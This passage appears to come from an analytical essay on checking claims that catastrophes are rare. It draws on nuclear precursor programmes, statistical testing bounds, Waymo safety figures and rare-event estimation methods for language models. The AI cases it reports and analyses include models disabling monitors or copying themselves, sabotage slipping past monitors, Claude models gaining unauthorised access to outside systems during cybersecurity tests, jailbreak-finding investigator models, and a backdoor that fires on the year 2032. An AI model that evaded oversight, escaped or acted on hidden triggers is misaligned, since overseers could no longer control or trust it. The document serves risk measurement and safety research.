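NASA had better evidence against the one in 100,000 figure than its run of safe flights. A chart of incidents in Johnson lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 flights before Challenger's last. These were precursor events, which are near misses or partial failures that must occur more often than the catastrophe they could lead to. If 14 of 24 flights had such a problem, and only one flight in 100,000 would end in a loss, then at most one sealing problem in about 58,000 could destroy a Shuttle.

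Nobody understood the seals well enough to justify such a figure. Feynman recounts that hot gas had eroded one seal by a third of its radius, and officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". The designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared the officials' argument to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette and taking comfort from that about the next.

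The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted precursors systematically since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plants must report certain faults and unplanned shutdowns, and reviewers discard about 85% of these reports as minor. For the rest, analysts enter the failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the event would have led to reactor core damage. For a fault that went undetected for a time, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

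At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in June 1985, the main supply of water to the steam generators failed, operators cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve did not close properly. Analysts put the chance of core damage at about one in 100. In 2002, the same plant had cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, among other faults, and analysts put the chance of core damage at six in 1,000.

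With enough reports, these figures give a rough estimate of how often accidents should happen:

accident rate ≈ sum of the precursors' conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation.

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the conditional probabilities of a core melt from events at 100 reactors should add up to about 0.005 a year. The 1985 event at Davis-Besse alone added about 0.01, as much as expected in two years.

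For the programme's first report, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 episodes of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). That is 46 times the 1975 study's rate for core melts, although severe core damage and a core melt are not quite the same. NRC noted that Three Mile Island itself was one of three major contributors to the estimate, so the figure was not based on near misses alone.

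Neither estimate looks very accurate now. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* was too low by a factor of four, and the precursor estimate was too high by a factor of about 11. The comparison is a little unfair to the precursor estimate, which described American plants in the 1970s. Operators made many changes after Three Mile Island, and the precursor estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. But the early risk models were also crude, and a precursor estimate can be no more accurate than the model used to convert near misses into a probability of disaster.

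A few events can also account for most of the total risk. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors over ten years, two of which carried about 65% of the risk. A company that published only the number of its near misses would leave out how serious each one was, which matters more than the count.

The NRC's ratings of inspection findings contrast with the verbal ratings in AI risk reports. For example, the NRC defines its "very low safety significance" category as an increase of less than one in a million in the probability of core damage.

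AI precursors might include a model disabling a monitor or trying to copy itself to an outside computer. Suppose that the catastrophe in the opening example can happen only after an attempt at self-copying, and that the developer and the critic agree that one attempt in 100 would lead to it. The developer's figure then implies one attempt a century, and the critic's implies one a year. Ten years without an attempt would favour the developer's figure by about 20,000 to 1, whereas ten years without a catastrophe would favour it by only 1.1 to 1.

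The higher ratio depends on that agreement, however. If the critic thinks half of all attempts would lead to catastrophe, the critic expects only one attempt every 50 years, and the ratio drops back to 1.1 to 1. Nuclear analysts have plant models to help settle such disputes, but there is no accepted equivalent for sabotage by an AI system. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025 for not publishing a number. When it raised its rating in August 2026 after incidents in cybersecurity tests, it was treating those incidents as something like precursors, but it had no model to show how large the change should be.

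The reports must also be complete. Sattison says the nuclear programme gathered data successfully because the law required reporting, inspectors were stationed at every plant and penalties were severe. But he warns against using its results to infer long-term trends in risk, because the analysts kept changing their selection criteria and models. An AI developer that improved its monitoring would have the same problem, since it would find more near misses even if its AI models had become safer.

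### Measurements that can invalidate a claim

Precursors are evidence about the chance of the final harm, but engineers can also test the individual claims on which a safety case rests. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Engineers keep taking the measurement while the product is in use. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds as stated, and they have to revisit the argument that depends on it.

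A safety indicator differs from an ordinary performance measure because it is tied to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, gives the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, but it may have little to do with crashes. Similarly, the hours a developer spends on adversarial testing are a safety indicator only if some claim in its safety case would fail when those hours fell.

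Later evidence could test Anthropic's argument that monitors would probably catch a misaligned model. Suppose a safety case claimed that monitors catch at least half of all sabotage attempts, and staff planted 200 fake attempts a month to check. If the monitors caught only 80 of the 200, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a result that bad would occur only about 0.3% of the time if the true rate were one half. The developer would have this evidence within a month, without waiting for real sabotage.

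A breach of this kind weakens the argument, but it doesn't reveal the new probability of catastrophe, which might have risen a hundredfold or hardly at all, depending on how much the argument relied on the monitors. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes connecting the indicators to the risk model behind the safety case, so that new measurements update the risk estimate as well as flag problems. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along taxiways, where engineers can describe the hazards and the barriers against them in some detail.

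A safety case that its owners update in this way is called a dynamic safety case. Cârlan and colleagues brought the idea to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The paper proposes a partly automated system for revising a case as a model and its surroundings change, and tries it on a template for cyber capabilities. Buhl and colleagues had already listed when and how to update a case after release as a topic for research.

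Frequent updating makes a safety case more useful to the people running the system, but it could make the probability claim harder to score. A developer might claim a one in 10,000 chance in January, see an indicator fail in March and change the figure to one in 500. If an accident follows in June, outsiders can tell which number was wrong only if the developer keeps every dated version and states the period each one covered. The January claim should still count against the developer if it was meant to hold for the year.

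### Catastrophes without precedent

Claims about catastrophes that have never happened are the hardest to check, because all three methods depend on knowledge we lack. Scorers can pool such a claim with others, but a good record on 1% estimates about model abilities is only weak evidence that a one in 10,000 estimate of AI causing a global disaster is accurate, because the two kinds of judgement may require quite different skills.

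Analysts can track precursors and safety indicators only for routes to disaster that someone has thought of. The nuclear record suggests this is a serious limitation. Of the three core melts that Benjamin and colleagues count, they attribute only Fukushima to a risk analysts had already recognised. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room instruments were inadequate, a factor the *Reactor Safety Study* had left out of the relevant calculation. Chernobyl began with human errors that the risk analyses of the time did not cover. An analyst who tracked only the expected precursors could have seen a reassuring record before Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

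If the catastrophe is human extinction, the fact that it hasn't happened is not evidence that the risk is low. Anyone who looks back to see whether humanity has survived will find that it has, whether the yearly risk was one in 10,000 or one in 100. Evidence that the risk is low would have to come from another source, such as an understanding of how the AI systems work.

Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin to calculated risks to cover what analysts have missed or underestimated. They base the margin's size on experience, for example a factor of five for the early Shuttle and four to ten for the *Reactor Safety Study*. An AI developer could adopt the practice, but it would have to guess the factor, which NASA and the nuclear industry learned from accidents.

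## How many tests does a low-probability claim need?

A model that passes 300 tests in a row may still fail once in every 100 uses. To support a claim that a model fails at most once in a million uses, at 95% confidence, testers need about three million runs without a failure. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, which repeated runs of an AI model usually are not.

### The rule of three

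Suppose a model fails on any one run with probability p, and no run affects another. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level. After a clean test, the 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

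p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Testers who do see failures can use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of the n runs fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

With no failures, only the first term is left, so the equation is the same as before. When failures are rare, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. The table gives the number of runs testers need at 95% confidence.

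| Failure rate to support | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

A model's true failure rate has to be well below the claimed rate for the model to have a good chance of passing. If a developer claims a failure rate of one in 10,000 and the true rate is half that, a test of 29,956 runs will produce no failures only 22% of the time. Even if the true rate is a tenth of the claimed rate, the model will fail the test about a quarter of the time.

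Retesting after a failure makes a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose a developer patches its model after each failed test and tries again, but the patches do nothing and the true failure rate stays at one in 10,000. Each test has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so the chance that at least one of five does is 23%. Readers therefore need to know about the failed tests as well as the clean one.

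### One in a million, a billion times

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of no failures in those billion queries, it would need a rate below about one in 20 billion. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, the developer would have to run about 58 billion test queries without a failure. By the same standard, a service of any size needs about 58 times as many test queries, all without a failure, as it will answer in use.

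One easy way to get test runs is to reuse past traffic. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the results for new kinds of failure. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

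### What 2,900 clean sessions would show

Part of the case in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report depends on tests that found little wrong. For example, the report claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely given Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that in many of the report's claims, Anthropic takes the fact that it has not seen a certain kind of misbehaviour as evidence that the risk is low.

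Suppose testers put a model through 2,900 independent sessions meant to provoke misbehaviour, and find none. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is 3/2,900, or about 0.1% of sessions. This bound applies only to sessions of that kind, which may not resemble real use, and only to misbehaviour the testers would recognise. If they would recognise only half of it, the bound on all misbehaviour doubles to about 0.2%.

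Completing 2,900 test sessions without an incident would be strong evidence against pervasive misalignment that the testers could detect. A model that misbehaved in one session out of 100 would have practically no chance of producing that result. But if the model misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in 100,000 sessions, the testers have a 97% chance of never encountering it in 2,900 sessions. Anthropic makes a separate claim about such context-dependent misalignment, and sessions without incidents are much weaker evidence for that claim.

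Some real failures are about this rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A random sample of 2,900 of those transcripts would have had a 94% chance of containing no incidents.

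Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a far lower rate than one in 47,000. But the wider search included many transcripts with no sign of internet access, and a model without internet access can't break into anyone's systems. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access, and dividing by that number gives one in 2.3 million. All of these figures are correct, but a developer that publishes one has to say what it divided by.

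### Why repeated runs are worth less than they seem

Testers often run each scenario many times because a language model's output is partly random, so its behavior may vary between runs. These runs are not independent. If something in a scenario encourages cheating, the model is likely to cheat in many of the runs; otherwise, it may never cheat, however often the testers repeat the scenario.

Statisticians describe this with a within-scenario correlation, ρ. It is zero if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and one if every run of a scenario has the same outcome. With m runs per scenario, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

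total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 100 scenarios of 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 310 independent ones. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs.

A simple example gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the model fails 30% of the time in some vulnerable scenarios and never in the rest, which produces a correlation of about 0.3. Thirty runs would almost certainly expose a vulnerable scenario, so if the test finds no failures, almost certainly none of the 100 scenarios was vulnerable. By the rule of three, up to 3% of all scenarios of this kind could still be vulnerable, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 30% of 3%, or 0.9%.

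The correlation doesn't fully determine the bound. If the failure rate varies smoothly across scenarios, following a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a bound of about 0.45%. Testers can't distinguish these patterns or estimate the correlation from a clean test, because it contains no failures to compare. They have to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

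Running each of the 100 scenarios 300 times would take ten times as many runs but raise the effective number only from about 310 to 330. Running 3,000 different scenarios once each would give an effective number of 3,000 if the scenarios were independent. They may not be, because testers tend to write scenarios from templates and run them on the same software. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, after a misconfiguration left the model connected to the internet. Thousands more runs of another partner's tests might not have revealed the problem.

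### Error bars that vanish

Researchers who report uncertainty in AI test results usually rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If a fraction f of n runs fail, the usual 95% interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n).

If there are no failures, f and the width of the interval are both zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even after only five runs.

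Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations of three to 100 questions, for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over every level of accuracy from zero to one, and the formula does much worse when failures are rare. If a model fails in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case the interval contains only zero and misses the true rate.

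Researchers can adjust the formula for related questions, but the adjustment also depends on differences between results, so it has no effect when a test finds no failures. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, because they consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. That is good advice for comparing two models' scores, but in a safety case it is better for an upper bound to be slightly too high than too low. Developers should also say whether their interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so after no failures in n tests its upper bound is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided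 interval.

### The limits of testing

Safety engineers faced the same problem when aircraft makers began using software for flight control. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their interest began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of failure-free operation to demonstrate this, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Strictly speaking, they would have to start the test again after every change to the software.

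In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give only about even odds that it will run for another 1,000. They considered other evidence, including formal proofs and the record of similar products, and found that none of it could justify a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours, even if the software really were that reliable. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

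Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, reached the same conclusion in 1993 and argued that backup systems do not solve the problem. Suppose two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million runs. But to confirm that rate directly, testers would have to count joint failures over the three million runs they were hoping to avoid. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it multiplies its model's failure rate by the rate at which a monitor misses failures.

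In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) warns against giving up on numbers altogether. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right for AI too, since auditors can test a claim of one failure in 10,000 queries, and being unable to test a claim of one in a billion is no reason to skip that test.

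### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use what engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one in detail. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief about the failure rate and the analyst assumes the least favourable prior that fits it.

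For example, an assessor might have confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than a low value, a. The developer wants to claim a rate of no more than b, which is higher than a. In the worst case, the rate is exactly a if the assessor is right and just above b if not. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

c(1 − a)ⁿ ÷ [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ].

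Suppose the claim is a rate of one in 10,000 and the assessor has a belief about a rate of one in 100,000. The table shows how many clean runs are needed for 95% confidence in the claim.

| Assessor's confidence before the test | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 70% | about 23,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |

The rule of three requires about 30,000 runs, so strong earlier evidence cuts the testing by almost three-quarters, while a belief at even odds saves nothing. (The comparison is rough, because the rule of three gives a confidence level for a method and the Bayesian formula gives a degree of belief.)

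The reduction in tests is justified only as far as evidence supports the assessor's confidence. For an aircraft part, that evidence might be decades of experience with similar parts. Anthropic argues similarly that experience with its earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" in the newer ones. But "unlikely" could mean that the assessor is 90% or 70% confident that the model is sound. In the example above, that difference changes the number of tests by a factor of almost three.

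### Driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

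Waymo's driverless taxis have driven well over 100 million miles. Suppose the total is 270 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and that the taxis have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

A distance of 270 million miles would be enough to measure injury crashes. If human drivers had, say, four per million miles, they would have about 1,080 over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have had about 190. Chance might shift a count of 190 by about 14% in either direction, far too little to explain the difference.

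The same mileage would be much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the 2016 benchmark would have only about three deaths over 270 million miles. Waymo's record includes deaths too. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him. Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused either crash, but the human death rate includes crashes that other drivers caused, so a fair comparison has to count both deaths.

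If those were the only two deaths in 270 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human benchmark. Drivers who matched the benchmark's death rate would have two or fewer deaths over this distance 44% of the time. A count of two deaths therefore could not establish that Waymo's cars are much less deadly than human drivers. They may well be, and a far lower rate of injury crashes would give some reason to think so.

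The total also combines miles driven by many versions of Waymo's software. Adding them up makes sense only if no update made the cars much more dangerous, and the record applies mainly to the kinds of road they drove on.

AI developers can collect runs far faster than Waymo can collect miles. At a billion queries a day, a chatbot handles three million in less than five minutes. But a failed answer is easier to miss than a fatal crash, so a developer that wants to count three million answers as failure-free has to check all of them, using a method reliable enough to catch a single failure.

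## Can rare failures be estimated without millions of tests?

Rare failures can sometimes be estimated without millions of tests, but every method that uses fewer tests relies on an assumption instead. A plain test records only whether each run failed, so a thousand clean runs look the same whether or not the model came close to failing. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and anyone with full access to the model can calculate how likely it was to write any given text. Researchers use these probabilities to extrapolate from the queries that come closest to causing a failure, to correct estimates drawn from an altered model that fails more often, and to train other models to search for failures.

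### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the "elicitation probability" of a query, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The aim is to predict how high these will be among 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000. The method has four steps:

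1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

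This assumes that the line stays straight. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives that assumption some support. The largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is nearly straight at the top end.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 at 10,000 and about 3.4 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to succeed about once in 2,400 attempts, which makes it hundreds of times riskier than any query in the test.

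Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. They generated 100,000 queries for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and calculated the chance that a model would reply with one particular sentence containing useful information. Because the sentence was fixed, they could calculate even a tiny probability in a single pass, without sampling any replies. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

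The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. So the typical forecast is useful, but a developer can't tell whether its own forecast is one of the bad ones. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse and was too low 72% of the time.

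The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answers to multiple-choice questions. Here the forecasts of the highest probability were off by only five percentage points on average. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act.

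A fixed sentence also misses replies that convey the same information in other words. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The method still worked fairly well, but this check took at least a million replies.

The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries a day would take six, which the paper describes as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out, and in a related experiment the forecasts overestimated more the further they extrapolated.

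Testers can also extrapolate from one model to another. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* blends the token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a copy altered to stop refusing requests. As the blend moves towards the original, the logarithm of its rate of compliance with harmful requests falls roughly in a straight line. Testers can therefore measure compliance where it is common and extend the line to the original model, using up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The straight line is again only an observed pattern and may not hold for other behaviours.

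### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling doesn't need a straight line. Testers draw runs from a "proposal", usually an altered version of the model that fails often, and give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. If p(y) is the chance that the original model produces run y, and q(y) is the chance that the proposal does, then

failure rate = average over the proposal's runs of [p(y)/q(y) if y is a failure, 0 if not].

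Suppose an AI agent asked to free up disk space deletes the backups once in 100,000 runs, and can delete them in only two ways.

| How the agent deletes the backups | Chance in the original model | Chance in the proposal | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a direct command | 2 in a million | 5% | 0.00004 |
| By running a clean-up script | 8 in a million | 20% | 0.00004 |

In 1,000 runs of the proposal, testers should see about 250 deletions. The estimate is 250 × 0.00004 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its typical error is about 5%, and plain sampling would need about 33 million runs to match that.

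Now suppose the proposal uses the direct command 25% of the time but runs the script only once in 100,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs will include no script deletions, in which case the estimate is about two in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, a single script deletion has a weight of 0.8 and pushes the estimate to about 80 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer who uses it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

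The method therefore assumes that the proposal covers every likely route to failure. Mixing in runs of the original model would prevent the huge weights, but the upper bound for a route that the proposal never takes would still come from those runs and the rule of three.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Wu and Hilton used both methods to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They tested tiny models of one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as Python code or Spanish words. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had established with 4.3 billion runs. They limited each estimation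 method to 65,536 runs.

The importance sampling methods search for inputs that would trigger the token. The better of the two activation methods needs no such search. It splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so n recordings yield n² artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton were still interested in using activations, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the chance of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

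*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches in the same setting. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not have. The activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu's own method often performed better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the older activation method could perform better when underestimates were penalized much more, which is closer to the situation in a safety case.

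Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) move from single tokens to whole responses in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They build the proposal by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. On the set of events they could verify best, which had rates below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when they counted the training of the copy. Once they had trained the copy of GPT-2, they needed only 128 samples per estimate, and 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

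Yang and colleagues look for problems by checking whether a few runs carry most of the weight. This is sensible, but it would not have caught the problem in the disk example. When the proposal misses the script, all 250 or so deletions have the same weight, so the check gives a perfect result.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a proposal. They pause the model at intervals, make extra copies of partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, and divide each answer's weight among its copies. This works well only if partial answers help predict how the full answers will end.

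In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would have found no toxic stories 84% of the time, while the best version of the new method estimated the rate as zero only about 3% of the time. When the researchers grouped the partial stories at random, the method estimated zero 91% of the time. Even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself, and by that measure it was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

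The method has a clearer advantage if someone later broadens the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, the true rate for another story prompt rose from about one in 23,000 to one in 3,500. Estimates that reused samples from a proposal built for the old definition were about 60% too low, while most of the new method's estimates were within about 2% of the true rate. A developer that reuses old samples after broadening its definition of harm could underestimate its failure rate in the same way.

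So far, the evidence for these methods is weakest for rare failures in large models, where developers need them most. Researchers can check an estimate of a one-in-a-billion event only by running the model billions of times, which is practical only for small models and simple events. Liu and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but the harmful replies they measured occurred between once in 26 attempts and once in 400.

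### Searching for failures with another model

The estimates above are for a given prompt or set of queries. Researchers can also train an investigator model, a language model that writes new prompts to bring out a particular behaviour, as Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) did in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Training one is hard when the behaviour is rare. If the target model misbehaves once in a million replies, the investigator almost never has a success to learn from.

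Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found a way round this in 2025. A proposal model writes a response that shows the behaviour, and the investigator earns a reward according to how likely the target would have been to write the same thing. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward as

λS(x, y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x),

where x is the investigator's prompt, y is the proposal's response, S measures how fully the response shows the behaviour, and λ sets how much that counts. As before, p and q are the chances that the target and the proposal would write y. The investigator can thus learn that it is getting closer before the target has ever misbehaved.

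Averaged over the proposal's responses, this reward also gives a lower bound on how likely the target is to misbehave, which Transluce calls the propensity bound. For example, suppose the proposal generates one of two replies, each half the time, and both are harmful, so S can be left out. The target would generate the first with probability 0.0004 and the second with probability 0.0001. The ratios p/q are 0.0008 and 0.0002, and averaging their logarithms, then exponentiating, gives a bound of 0.0004. The target's true rate of harmful replies to this prompt is at least 0.0005, the sum of the two probabilities, and any other harmful replies it might generate would raise that rate without raising the bound.

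A lower bound on the failure rate can refute a claim that failures are rare, but it cannot confirm one. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one request in 100,000 gets a harmful answer. If an investigator finds a type of prompt that gets one at least 1% of the time, and usage records show that one request in 500 is of that type, the overall rate is at least one in 50,000 and the claim is false. If the highest lower bound the investigator can find is one in a billion, the claim might be true, or the model might often give harmful answers that the search missed. A failed search can still be useful evidence if the investigator has a good record of finding failures planted by testers, but that evidence comes from the record rather than the bound.

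In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce says its investigators found that several open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann acknowledged in a talk that its techniques do not show how likely such situations are in the real world (Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). Without that information, a bound can refute only claims about particular prompts.

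A bound is also only as reliable as the judge that decides what counts as a failure. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), from Transluce, catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models. An early version of its automated judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. Automated searches tend to exploit such errors, so the researchers had people review the transcripts and revised the judge's rules until its verdicts matched theirs. Once a search has found a prompt, its failure rate is easy to measure by sampling many more replies. The researchers did this and found that some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others in almost all of them.

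### Triggers and long tasks

Hilton's *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If none of the test queries suggests that date, the ten riskiest queries contain no information about the trigger, and a line fitted to their scores will miss it, however well it fits. Importance sampling over replies to a fixed prompt will also miss the trigger if the prompt doesn't suggest the date. An investigator might try a prompt set in 2032, but if the model behaves normally in 2031, testing that year would give no hint that the trigger was close.

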